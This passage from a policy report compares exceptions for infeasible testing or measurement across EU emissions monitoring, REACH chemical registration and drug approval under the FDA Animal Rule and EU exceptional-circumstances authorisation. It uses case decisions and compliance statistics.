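| 5% | 10 years | €400,000 | €60,000 | Yes |
| 5% | 5 years | €400,000 | €120,000 | Yes |
| 3% | 10 years | €80,000 | €60,000 | Yes |
| 3% | 5 years | €80,000 | €120,000 | No |

Even a high cost estimate does not change the outcome when the present meter is poor, but a small change to the new meter's assumed working life can decide the case when the present meter is close to the required standard. An operator that wants to avoid the expense therefore has reason to present its old meter as nearly good enough and its new one as short-lived.

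In an example from the European Commission, a plant must replace a broken meter on a fuel that produces 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. One model costs €40,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.8 percent, which just misses the tier 3 limit of 2.5 percent. Another costs €70,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.1 percent. Only the €30,000 difference counts, since the plant needs a meter anyway. The operator spreads it over five years because conditions on the site are rough, which makes the cost €6,000 a year. The benefit is 0.3 percent of 120,000 tonnes at €80 a tonne, or €28,800, so the authority can require the better meter. If the operator had persuaded the authority that the conditions would destroy a meter in one year, the annual cost would have been €30,000 and the plant could have used the cheaper model.

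The formula in that example also slightly favors operators. The better meter would reduce uncertainty by 0.7 percentage points, but the formula counts only the 0.3 points needed to reach the tier 3 limit. Counting the full improvement would have raised the benefit to €67,200.

So the formula moves part of the discretion into the inputs. This is still a gain, because outsiders can check the inputs. An official who doubts the cost can ask for a second quote, and one who doubts the uncertainty can ask for calibration records, whereas no record could have settled an argument about how much accuracy is worth. Article 17 is the weak point, because an operator whose costs are too low to qualify under the formula has an incentive to describe the same difficulty as technical, and the authority has no numerical test for technical claims.

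### When no tier works

A few plants cannot meet even tier 1. Article 22 of the regulation lets them use a "fall-back methodology", which is any method outside the tiers that meets an overall limit on uncertainty. The European Commission explains that some plants have reasonably precise methods that do not fit the system, and that without Article 22 they would be in "pseudo-non-compliance".

The operator must first show that, for at least one major or minor source stream, each of the two preferred methods is either technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. These methods are calculating emissions at tier 1 and measuring them in the chimney at tier 1.

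The guidance gives the example of a plant that burns scrap from electronic devices in a rotary kiln. The scrap is so mixed that no sample represents it well, so the operator might estimate its carbon content from the heat and materials entering and leaving the kiln. The rest of the plant uses ordinary tiers, in line with the Commission's advice to limit the fallback to as small a part of the plant as possible.

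An operator that uses the fallback has four obligations. It must keep the uncertainty in the whole plant's emissions within 7.5, 5.0 or 2.5 percent, depending on the plant's size. Every year it must carry out a full uncertainty assessment of those emissions and submit the result with its emissions report, for the verifier to examine. It must justify the fallback again in its periodic improvement reports. If the conditions for the fallback no longer hold, it must change its monitoring plan and return to the tiers.

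The whole-plant limit works differently from the tiers, because accurate measurements in one part of the plant can make up for poor ones in another. When the errors are independent of each other, the standard way to combine them is

U(total) = √[(U₁E₁)² + (U₂E₂)² + …] / (E₁ + E₂ + …)

In the Commission's example, a coal boiler emits 400,000 tonnes, natural gas adds 100,000 and the scrap kiln adds 50,000, while some other streams are small enough to ignore. The plant is in category C, so the limit on its total uncertainty is 2.5 percent. If the uncertainty is 2.5 percent for the boiler's emissions and 1.5 percent for those from gas, the estimate for the scrap could have an uncertainty of 18 percent and the total would still be just under 2.5 percent.

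If the kiln stood alone on its own site, it would be a category A plant and would have to achieve 7.5 percent. The same kiln, burning the same scrap, can face a much weaker requirement if it stands next to a big, well-measured boiler. This is defensible if the only aim is an accurate total, which is what the carbon market needs. It would be harder to defend for a hazard that one part of a plant could cause alone, since good measurements elsewhere would not reduce the danger.

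The EU duty to reconsider whether a plant can meet the standard is formally stronger than the comparable duty in section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act, because operators themselves must reopen the question on a schedule. But small (category A) plants file an improvement report only every five years, so a cheaper technique could be on the market for most of that time before anyone had to consider it.

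### How many plants use the fallback

In 2024, 31 installations in 12 countries used the fallback, according to the European Commission. It covered about 2.0 million tonnes of emissions, and one Dutch installation with a complex layout accounted for 52 percent of that. The other 30 averaged a little over 30,000 tonnes each. Six more installations used the fallback than in 2023, but the emissions it covered were 0.6 million tonnes lower.

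The trading system had 8,704 installations in 2024, which emitted about 1,033 million tonnes. The fallback applied to roughly one installation in 280 and about 0.2 percent of emissions.

Such low use probably has several causes. The tiers accommodate most plants, and the one-step and two-step concessions accommodate many of the rest. Trivial streams don't need the fallback. The yearly assessment presumably also discourages operators, and the Commission warns them about the paperwork. It is harder to say how much strict authorities contribute, because a count of plants using the fallback leaves out those that asked for it and were refused.

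More operators would probably have used the Article 22 fallback if it had been cheap and easy. An operator gains little from a false claim under that article, since it would replace a meter with a yearly statistical assessment of the whole plant and still have to meet an accuracy limit. Dropping one tier is more tempting because the operator keeps its old meter and avoids the yearly assessment. This may partly explain why 97 of the largest plants had that concession, while only 31 plants of any size used the fallback.

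### When the authority makes the estimate

If an operator submits no verified report, or one that does not comply with the regulation, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the plant's emissions. This estimate is separate from the fallback, though the two are easy to confuse. The regulation defines "conservative" as using assumptions that ensure the year's emissions are not underestimated.

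An operator using the fallback has obtained permission in advance and reports its own best estimate, with no surcharge for uncertainty. If an operator fails to report, the authority sets a conservative default that errs on the high side, and the operator must surrender allowances to match. This is milder than the fixed capital charge that banks face on funds whose contents they can't see, but it is based on the same idea. If the authority's estimate is 10,000 tonnes too high, the operator pays about €800,000 for allowances it would not have needed if it had reported properly. An operator that fails to surrender enough allowances on time also pays a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances.

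The EU thus reserves the conservative default for operators that fail to report properly, and requires only more paperwork from those with a proven difficulty. That seems fair to the operator of the scrap kiln, which is not to blame for having scrap it cannot measure. But once the authority has accepted its case, the operator has little financial reason to look for a better method. A surcharge that grew with the uncertainty would provide one, but it would also charge some plants for emissions they never produced.

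### Who checks the inputs

Nobody appears to have documented widespread abuse of the fallback, but this is only mildly reassuring because the most likely form of abuse would be hard to detect. An operator could assume a short working life for a meter, or an optimistic figure for its current uncertainty, and still have an approved monitoring plan and an arithmetically correct calculation.

National authorities differ widely in how closely they check installations' emissions reports. According to the European Commission's staff paper, 21 of the 27 jurisdictions with figures compared every report with the monitoring plan in 2024, but Czechia compared 45 percent, Austria 20 percent, Belgium 7 percent and Sweden 5 percent. Some large countries also analysed only a minority of reports in depth, with Germany at 27 percent and France at 30 percent.

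Authorities rejected 37 verified reports from installations in 2024, 30 of them in France. French plants may have made more mistakes, but it is at least as likely that French officials checked for different things or rejected reports more readily.

These figures measure the checking of annual reports, whereas an authority assesses a claim of unreasonable cost when it approves the monitoring plan. Sweden's authority may well examine plans carefully and then check reports less closely. An accredited verifier also checks every report before it reaches the authority. Of the 94 verifiers for installations in 2024, accreditation bodies suspended one and withdrew accreditation from none. But the operator hires the verifier, whose main job is to check whether the report follows the approved plan, not whether the authority should have approved that plan.

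Later checks matter because an exception can stop being justified after approval. A plant may burn more fuel, which raises the benefit of a better meter, or meters may become cheaper. Operators must regularly review their monitoring plans and improve them where that is feasible at reasonable cost. An authority that checks one report in twenty against its plan relies largely on the operator to notice when an exception is no longer justified.

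## Toxicity tests declared impossible under EU chemicals law

A company that registers a chemical in the EU can leave out a toxicity test without prior approval, whereas an operator in the EU carbon market needs approval before it can measure its emissions less accurately. The company decides that an exception applies, writes its reasons into the registration dossier and keeps making the substance. The regulator might examine those reasons later.

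The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell a substance they should have registered but haven't.

### Three ways out of a test

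REACH sets standard information requirements that grow as production passes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Even a small producer must find out whether its substance causes skin allergies. From 100 tonnes, the requirements include a test for signs of poisoning in rats dosed for 90 days and a test for harm to unborn young.

Some exceptions apply to only one test. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which amended the requirements, lets a company skip the 90-day study if a reliable 28-day study has already found severe toxicity and can be used to estimate the highest harmless dose over 90 days. This exception is fairly uncontroversial because the shorter study has largely answered the question.

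The general exceptions are in Annex XI, and REACH calls them adaptations. The legal text, which reachonline.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces, gives three grounds:

| Ground | What the company argues | What takes the place of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing is not scientifically necessary | Other evidence already answers the question | Older studies, computer models, tests on cells, results from similar substances, or a combination |
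| Testing is technically not possible | The properties of the substance prevent the test | Nothing |
| Exposure makes testing unneeded | People and the environment have too little contact with the substance | An assessment of exposure and of the measures that limit it |

Cost is not a ground for omitting a test under REACH, which therefore has no equivalent of the carbon market's formula for deciding when an expense is unreasonable. A company that finds a test too expensive must justify omitting it on scientific, technical or exposure-related grounds.

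The exposure argument often rests on weak evidence. Three environmental and health groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust, pointed out in their *Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI* (2025) that dossiers generally contain poor information about how people use a substance and do not adequately cover every use over its life.

### A preferred test that the law also discourages

Standard toxicity tests usually harm and kill animals, so REACH makes animal testing a last resort. Article 13 requires companies to generate information on human toxicity "whenever possible" by means other than tests on vertebrates (reachonline.eu, *Article 13*). Even so, *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) put the number of animals used for three kinds of study at about 2.9 million by December 2022, and estimated that further tests in preparation would need about 1.3 million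 more.

The law thus favours the standard test for the information it provides, but also discourages it because it harms animals. An adaptation is partly a concession to the company and partly something the law encourages it to try.

A company must send ECHA a testing proposal before running one of the longer animal studies. ECHA then asks outsiders for any information that would make the study unnecessary, and decides whether the study may go ahead. So a company needs permission to run the preferred test but not to skip it. This is a sensible way to protect animals, but it makes skipping the test the easier option for a company that would rather not know the result.

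### What counts as technically impossible

The second ground in Annex XI is the closest thing in REACH to a pure infeasibility clause. According to reachonline.eu's *Testing is technically not possible*, a company may omit a test when it cannot conduct the study "as a consequence of the properties of the substance". The examples are very volatile, highly reactive or unstable substances, substances that may catch fire or explode when mixed with water, and substances that a laboratory cannot label with a radioactive tracer when the study requires one. The company must also follow the official test method's guidance on the method's technical limits.

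Suppose a substance ignites on contact with water and the missing test would expose fish to it. The company would describe the reaction, give the evidence for it and explain why no version of the fish test avoids the problem. If the official method explains how to test difficult substances, the company has to follow that advice before it can call the test impossible.

This rule is narrower than the equivalent one in the carbon market, where an operator can argue that it lacks the resources to meet a requirement in time. A chemical company can't cite a fully booked laboratory or a late start, because neither is a property of the substance.

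Documentation is the weak point in the rules on technically impossible tests. Annex XI specifies in some detail what a company must document when it combines several sources of evidence, but its section on technical impossibility has no such list. ECHA can check the justification for any adaptation, so an unsupported claim is risky. Still, in April 2025 the Commission proposed an explicit duty to justify why testing is not possible, and HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust supported it. The section also sets no expiry date for the exemption and does not require companies to return to the test if laboratories find a way to run it.

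### Why read-across became the main route

Few substances explode in water, so companies mostly rely on the first ground, and above all on read-across. In read-across, a company predicts the hazard of one substance from test results on similar ones. Chemists call the tested substance the source and the untested one the target. If three members of a chemical family differ only in the length of a carbon chain, and the shortest and longest have similar effects in rats, a company might reasonably predict the effects of the middle one. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a comparable exception for a "similarly safe" model.)

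Besides showing that two molecules have similar structures, the company has to explain why they should also be similar in the particular effect that the missing test would have measured. Molecules with similar structures can break down in the body into different products, one of them poisonous.

The most recent figures come from *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives*, an account by the consultancy CIRS of a report that ECHA submitted in June 2026. For registrations between 2008 and July 2025, adaptations made up about 36.7 percent and experimental studies 31.9 percent. Read-across alone made up 24.4 percent, or two thirds of all adaptations. Data waiving, in which a company gives a reason for supplying no data, made up 6.4 percent, combining several weaker sources 3.2 percent, and computer models of toxicity 2.7 percent.

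CIRS describes these as proportions of registrants, but they are more likely proportions of individual data entries, because the four kinds of adaptation add up exactly to the total. They would not if many registrants used more than one kind. Earlier figures also show that adaptations were common. Food Packaging Forum, summarising ECHA's 2020 report, wrote that companies had used at least one adaptation for nearly 70 percent of substances. ECHA's own summary of that report, *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for REACH*, covered more than 12,000 substances and found experimental studies that followed the specified guidelines in only about 27 percent of cases.

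Read-across is popular partly for good reasons. One study on rats can serve a whole family of substances, which saves animals and money. Tests on cells have largely replaced animal tests for skin and eye irritation, but no single non-animal method can yet replace the long studies of repeated doses or cancer, where the stakes are highest. A company that wants to avoid those animal studies has few options other than read-across.

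### Use first, review later

Under Annex XI, a registrant "may adapt" the standard tests and ECHA "may assess" the adaptations. The registrant therefore certifies its own claim unless ECHA decides to check it.

REACH at first required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. According to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, a notice on the trade site chemeurope.com, the agency had concluded 1,130 checks by the end of 2013. That was 5.7 percent of the dossiers above 100 tonnes from the first registration deadline, in 2010. About 70 percent of the checks covered only part of the dossier. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent. Assent, a compliance-software firm, reports in *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* that ECHA plans to check about 30 percent of all registered substances by 2027.

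The company bears the burden of production and, in effect, the burden of persuasion, since an inadequately justified adaptation fails when ECHA checks it. But these burdens have no effect if ECHA never checks the dossier. If ECHA picks one dossier in twenty at random, as under the old minimum, a company whose argument would fail any check has a 95 percent chance of keeping its adaptation. If ECHA picks one in five, the chance is 80 percent. ECHA also selects dossiers that look suspicious, so a weak dossier's actual chance is lower.

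A company that loses the dispute must usually supply the study that it owed from the start. ECHA can't fine companies, but it informs the national authorities, who may impose penalties for the period in which the dossier fell short. If they do nothing, the company has delayed the study by several years at little cost beyond what it spent arguing its case.

Under REACH, ECHA has only the weaker evidence until the dispute over whether a toxicity test is possible ends. By contrast, an American plant that wants to use its own emissions test has to keep using the specified one until it is allowed to switch.

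### Seven years over a 90-day study

In December 2014, the Italian manufacturer Polynt registered a substance in the highest tonnage band (1,000 tonnes or more a year) and offered read-across instead of a 90-day study on rats. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021) in case A-009-2020 describes the events that followed.

| Date | Event | Time since registration |
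|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2014 | Polynt registers the substance, using read-across | |
| 18 December 2017 | ECHA rejects the read-across and requires the study by 3 January 2019 | 3 years |
| 3 January 2019 | Polynt submits a revised read-across instead of the study | 4 years |
| 3 May 2019 | Polynt tells ECHA that it has stopped making the substance | 4 years 4 months |
| 30 June 2020 | ECHA finds that the dossier still lacks the information | 5 years 6 months |
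| 9 November 2021 | The Board of Appeal issues its decision | 6 years 10 months |

For more than four of those years, Polynt could still make the substance. ECHA took three years to reach its first decision and allowed another year for the study. On the last day, Polynt submitted another argument, which REACH permits because a company can answer a demand for a study with an acceptable adaptation. ECHA told Polynt in less than two months that the new argument was inadequate, but didn't issue a formal decision until the following year.

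Polynt then argued that the study had become impossible. A fire had stopped its supplier from producing a raw material, and Polynt said the alternatives on the market would yield a different substance. Polynt alleged a breach of the articles on registration rather than making a claim under Annex XI, but the Board still had to consider whether anyone could do the test.

The Board rejected this argument, holding that Polynt "has not established that it would be impossible" to perform the study because it lacked a suitable sample. Showing that the raw materials differed in composition was not enough, and ECHA did not have to find a sample or prove that one existed. Polynt's position was also awkward because it had argued elsewhere in the same appeal that ECHA should have pursued another registrant, which was still making the substance.

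Under Article 50, ECHA can't request further information from a company that has stopped production, except in some cases of long-term risk. The Board held that this rule did not cancel a request ECHA had already made. Otherwise a company could rely on an adaptation for years, lose the dispute over it, and then avoid the study by closing the production line. But a company that stops production before ECHA's first decision does avoid the study, even if it relied on an invalid adaptation until then.

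The other registrant was in a better position than Polynt because ECHA had addressed its 2017 decision only to Polynt and so could not bring the other company into the follow-up. ECHA would presumably have had to start a new check to demand the same study from that company.

Unlike Polynt, which offered existing evidence, the Danish manufacturer Cheminova registered a substance in 2013 with a waiver in which it promised to fill two data gaps by read-across from a study that did not yet exist. The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2018) in that case found that ECHA had used the wrong legal procedure to assess the read-across, but also said that ECHA had no duty to wait while the company improved its justification. ECHA's 2016 decision had set a deadline of May 2018 for the missing studies, five years after the registration.

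The delays continue. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* for the solvent propiononitrile gives companies until February 2026 to supply data missing from a dossier they submitted in February 2021, including skin allergy information that doesn't require animal testing.

### How often the dossiers fall short

ECHA found that 69 percent of the dossiers it checked up to 2013 were non-compliant. In a later round that Assent describes, it asked for more information in 211 evaluations, about 75 percent of the total. The most direct figure for adaptations is that ECHA has rejected 75 percent of read-across in compliance checks, which *REACH out-numbered!* attributes to the agency.

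ECHA chooses some dossiers to check because they look weak, so its sample will contain more failures than a random sample would. These figures therefore don't show that three quarters of all read-across is bad. German government researchers avoided this bias by examining dossiers in bulk.

Their first study, published in 2015, covered 1,932 dossiers from the 2010 deadline. ECHA (2015) told companies that the researchers had spent five months checking seven kinds of information by hand and sorting the results into categories. "Compliant" and "non-compliant" referred to the project's own criteria, and "complex" meant that the screening could not reach a conclusion. The German chemical industry association VCI (2015) noted that the researchers had put off read-across and waivers to a second phase, so the complex cases included those most relevant here.

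Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) carried out that second phase at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and reported it in *REACH Compliance*. They checked whether waivers and adaptations met formal criteria and examined some in more depth. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) did the same for substances in the next tonnage band in a later part of *REACH Compliance*. The percentages below are ranges across different kinds of information, such as effects on reproduction or breakdown in the environment.

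| Study | Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Adequate | Inadequate | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 or more | 1,814 | 19–56% | 12–61% | 12–61% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2020 | 100 to 1,000 | 2,053 screened, 500 checked further | 14–57% (average 45%) | 9–46% (average 24%) | 11–76% (average 31%) |

"Adequate" includes both a proper standard test and a well-supported adaptation. "Inadequate" means that essential information was missing or needed to be amended, so it covers simple gaps as well as failed adaptations.

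In the 2020 study, at least 24 percent of the pieces of information were inadequate. If every undecided case were also inadequate, the figure would be 55 percent. Assent's article wrongly treats the 24 percent as a share of dossiers. A dossier contains several pieces of information and falls short if any one of them is inadequate, so the share of dossiers that fell short was higher, at least 46 percent in the same study.

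The German figures represent registrations in general better than ECHA's do, and they are less alarming. They still imply that a large share of dossiers have at least one serious gap years after companies submitted them. These claims are also hard to review. A team of government toxicologists with no commercial interest in the outcome could not decide almost a third of the cases within the scope of its project.

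### Does ECHA reject sound alternatives?

Another explanation for the high rejection rate, given by companies and animal-protection groups, is that ECHA asks for too much. The two have often been on the same side. The PETA International Science Consortium intervened in support of Cheminova, and Cruelty Free Europe intervened in a larger dispute over 14 zinc-based substances made by Lubrizol, Chevron Oronite and others.

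Humane World for Animals, formerly Humane Society International, argues that animal testing is a first resort in many cases because regulators "rigidly" enforce long lists of animal-based requirements. In a later paper (2026), the group asked the Commission to make the Annex XI adaptations usable in practice and to enforce the last-resort rule more clearly.

In the zinc dispute, the companies first proposed to test one substance and predict the effects of the other 13 from it. They later proposed to test four and predict nine, leaving one out of the group. *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), in joined cases A-016-2019 to A-029-2019, gives ECHA's reasons for refusing. The substances were variable mixtures, and the companies' data did not reflect how much the mixtures varied in composition. The companies also had not clearly defined which chemicals belonged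 in the group.

The prediction also depended on the body absorbing very little of each substance. The companies planned experiments to confirm this but did not say how they would design them or what result would count as "low absorption". ECHA was right to object, because without a threshold set in advance, the companies could have interpreted almost any result as support. The companies argued in their appeal that ECHA had misjudged the grouping and breached the last-resort rule, among other things. ECHA had first demanded studies on two of these substances in November 2014, then withdrawn its decisions over a procedural error. The dispute was still before the Board at the start of 2021.

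The critics are right that a rejected prediction may still be accurate, since ECHA often rejects an adaptation because the company has not justified it well enough. The best evidence would come from comparing rejected predictions with the results of the tests that ECHA then ordered. ECHA's strictness would look justified if those tests often found hazards that the companies had missed, but if they mostly confirmed the predictions, ECHA would be requiring animal tests because of poor paperwork.

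CIRS, which sells registration services to companies and has little reason to flatter ECHA, says that justifications vary considerably in quality and often fail to meet the legal requirements. This suggests that many rejections are the companies' own fault, though it doesn't show that ECHA's standard is the right one.

### The 2021 changes and the abandoned revision

In June 2021 the Commission tightened Annex XI, with effect from 8 January 2022. It described the changes mainly as clarifications of what ECHA already did. Annex XI lets companies rely on existing data from tests that don't follow the official methods, so that nobody has to repeat an old study. In one of these changes, the Commission specified that data generated since 1 June 2008 do not count as existing, so a company can no longer commission a non-standard test and present it as old evidence.

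The Commission also required companies that combine several sources of evidence to take account of what the standard study would have shown, summarise each source thoroughly, and explain why the sources together support a conclusion. For read-across, it clarified how companies should establish similarity and what they must document, particularly for mixtures of variable composition. It also stopped companies from skipping certain environmental studies merely because a substance dissolves poorly in fat, when other properties could make it accumulate or stick to soil. The Commission did not mention technical impossibility in its stated reasons for the regulation.

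The Commission planned to go further in a full revision of REACH, announced in 2020, partly to improve the compliance of dossiers. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal review body, rejected the draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not go ahead, according to The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, says the Commission will instead adapt REACH through comitology, a procedure for changing technical annexes without reopening the whole law.

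Annex XI could still change to include a duty to justify technical impossibility. The Commission's 2025 ideas also included letting companies conclude from an adaptation that a substance does not have a given hazard. HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust opposed this because a method too weak to detect a hazard can't rule one out. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar point about hydrogen chloride and cancer. *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the Commission adopted a roadmap in June 2026 for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessment. The roadmap increases the pressure to accept alternatives. At the start of September, it was not yet clear which proposals would survive, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026).

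A new annex could make companies justify their exceptions more fully. It probably couldn't make them get ECHA's approval before production starts, because ECHA's power to check dossiers comes from the main articles of REACH, which the Commission has decided not to reopen.

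## Drugs approved without the usual human trials

A company can sell a chemical in the EU for years before anyone reads its reasons for leaving out a test, but American and European regulators must approve each medicine before it goes on sale. The preferred way to show that a medicine works is a controlled human trial, in which researchers give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, ideally assigning patients at random. If the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in how they fare probably comes from the drug.

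The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if the company supplies "substantial evidence" that it is effective. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Rare disease in focus at FDA new draft guidance* (2026), the application must demonstrate this to the agency's satisfaction. The company must therefore both produce the evidence and persuade the FDA, and it can't sell the drug if the agency's reviewers remain undecided. A company that calls a human trial infeasible still has to prove effectiveness, but it asks the FDA to accept another kind of proof.

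### The Animal Rule

Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with anthrax to find out whether a drug saves them, and too few people catch the inhaled form of the disease for an ordinary trial. In 2002 FDA responded to such cases with regulations known as the Animal Rule, under which a company can prove effectiveness in animals. (EU chemicals law, by contrast, treats animal tests as a last resort.)

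The rule covers only drugs against lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. Under FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2002), it applies only if human efficacy studies would be unethical because researchers would have to expose healthy volunteers to the substance, and if field trials, which study people after an accident or an attack, are infeasible before approval. A company can't use the rule on grounds of cost, or if FDA could approve the drug on ordinary human evidence. The company must still show that the drug is safe in people (FDA, *Animal Rule Information*).

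The animal evidence has to meet four more conditions, which appear for biological products in section 601.91 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014):

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species that should respond as humans do. One species is enough only if it is a well-established model of the human disease.
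3. The outcome in animals is clearly related to the benefit that doctors want in people, which is usually survival.
4. Data from animals and people allow FDA to choose an effective human dose.

If the evidence meets these conditions, FDA can conclude that the drug is "reasonably likely" to benefit people. The company must then return to the preferred method by studying the drug in patients once that becomes feasible and ethical. It must submit a plan for this study with its original application. Without a plan made in advance, an outbreak could be over before researchers had designed a trial. FDA can withdraw its approval if the company doesn't carry out the study with due diligence or if the study fails to confirm a benefit. Meanwhile, patients must receive information explaining that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals.

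FDA has used the Animal Rule only about twenty times. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals* lists a tablet against the nerve agent soman, approved in October 2024, and four products from the agency's centre for biologics. The rule is too narrow to be of much use to a company that only wants to avoid an expensive trial.

### An antibody for anthrax

Raxibacumab, which the FDA approved in December 2012, is an antibody against inhaled anthrax. Anthrax bacteria release a toxin that can keep doing damage after antibiotics have killed the bacteria. The drug's mechanism was well understood. The antibody attaches to one part of the toxin and stops the toxin from entering cells.

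The developer, Human Genome Sciences, and outside colleagues published its main experiments in 2009. The researchers had rabbits and macaques inhale about 200 times the dose of spores that would kill half of them. They waited for signs of infection, such as toxin in the blood, and then gave each animal a placebo or one intravenous dose of 40 milligrams of the antibody per kilogram of body weight.

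| Species | Survived on placebo | Survived on raxibacumab | Length of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | None | 8 of 18 (44%) | 14 days |
| Monkeys | None of 12 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 28 days |

If the antibody had no effect, a gap this wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand in the rabbits, and less often in the monkeys. More than 300 healthy people also took the drug, which let the company check its safety and confirm that the same dose per kilogram gave them enough antibody in the blood.

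The evidence is weaker that the antibody helps when added to antibiotics, which a patient with anthrax would receive in any case. In another experiment, researchers let the disease advance further in rabbits before treating them. Of the rabbits given only the antibiotic levofloxacin, 24 of 37 survived (65 percent), compared with 32 of 39 (82 percent) given both drugs. This is encouraging, but a difference at least that large would appear about 9 percent of the time even if the antibody added nothing. Inhaled anthrax has been too rare for anyone to settle the question in people.

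### When an outbreak supplied the patients

Researchers did get a partial check on another Animal Rule drug, tecovirimat, which the FDA approved for smallpox in 2018. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the evidence came from monkeys infected with the related mpox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox. Most treated animals survived, and nearly all untreated ones died.

Mpox spread around the world in 2022, which let researchers study people infected with the virus given to the monkeys. Results reported in 2024 from a randomised trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed that tecovirimat did not clear their skin lesions faster than a placebo. An international trial stopped enrolling patients that December after an interim analysis also showed no benefit.

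Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox. The researchers gave the monkeys a huge dose of virus and counted deaths. Under 2 percent of the patients in the Congolese trial died, so that trial could show little about whether the drug improves survival. Even so, the results are a reason to trust the animal evidence less. The US National Institutes of Health sponsored both trials. The manufacturer's duty under the Animal Rule concerns smallpox, the approved use, so an mpox outbreak arguably did not trigger it. A duty to return to human testing would be more useful if it also covered the most similar disease available for study.

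### Exceptional circumstances in Europe

The EU authorised tecovirimat in January 2022 under a much broader exception, called authorisation under exceptional circumstances. It can apply to a medicine for any disease and has existed since 1993, according to EUPATI's patient guide *Non-standard marketing authorisations*.

Article 22 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The company must show that it is "unable to provide comprehensive data" on efficacy and safety for "objective, verifiable reasons". An annex to the directive limits these to three grounds:

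- The disease is so rare that nobody could reasonably expect the company to supply full evidence.
- The present state of scientific knowledge does not allow it.
- Collecting the evidence would violate medical ethics.

The word "reasonably" in the first ground probably allows regulators to consider cost, though cost is not on the list. A company could find enough patients for a trial in most rare diseases if it recruited in enough countries for enough years, so a regulator who accepts that ground is partly deciding how much effort to demand.

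The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates most new medicines for the EU, reviews each of these authorisations every year. EMA's *Annual re-assessment* says the review covers the medicine's benefits and risks and the obligations EMA has placed on the company. The medicine can't stay on the market without this review. By comparison, the operator of a small plant in the EU carbon market may go five years before having to justify the plant's weaker measurements again.

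Conditional authorisation is a separate EU route for medicines whose full data are not yet available. The applicant must be likely to supply the data after approval. The authorisation lasts a year at a time and becomes an ordinary one once the company has supplied the data. In the route's first ten years, to 2016, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations. By then, 11 had become ordinary, after about four years on average, and regulators had revoked none.

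Having two routes forces a company to say whether a trial is impossible or only slow. If it says impossible, it accepts yearly reviews with no expectation of ever reaching ordinary status, and if it says slow, it has to finish the trial. Many infeasibility clauses let a company blur the two claims. EMA usually grants no more than a handful of exceptional authorisations a year.

The EU has just replaced its pharmaceutical laws. The European Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, and the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, but most provisions apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines. The European Commission's original proposal kept a separate article on exceptional circumstances, according to the list of articles in EU Monitor's *Artikelen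 bij COM(2023)192* (2023). Applicants can expect to face the 2001 test and the yearly review for at least most of the next two years.

### When the regulator must justify the better test

Once a drug is on sale in the United States, the burden of proof moves to FDA. Under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, FDA can order a company to investigate a serious safety risk. Before it requires a more demanding method, FDA must explain why the least demanding one would be insufficient.

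| What FDA wants to order | What FDA must first determine |
|---|---|
| A study, such as an analysis of medical records | Reports of side effects and FDA's own monitoring of health databases will not be sufficient |
| A clinical trial | A study of that kind will not be sufficient |

Before approval, a company has to explain why it can't run a human trial, but the burden then shifts to FDA, which has to explain after approval why it needs one. If nobody can show whether medical records would reveal the risk, the company doesn't have to prove anything and the weaker method stays in use.

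There are good reasons for this reversal. Trials are expensive, expose patients to risk, and are not always the best way to find a rare side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no cases, whereas the records of a million patients who took it should contain about 100. Records are less reliable when doctors give the drug mainly to sicker people, because those patients would have had more problems, such as heart attacks, even without it.

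FDA also has to predict how well the cheap methods would work without having tried them. A strict court could make that very difficult. In practice the burden has been light, since FDA usually makes the determination in a few standard sentences of the approval letter. A company waiting for approval has little reason to dispute them, but a company might well object if FDA ordered a trial of a drug it had been selling for ten years.

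The burden shifts back to the company once FDA has issued the order. A company that misses a deadline is in violation, and may be fined, unless it demonstrates what FDA considers "good cause".

### Studies that came late

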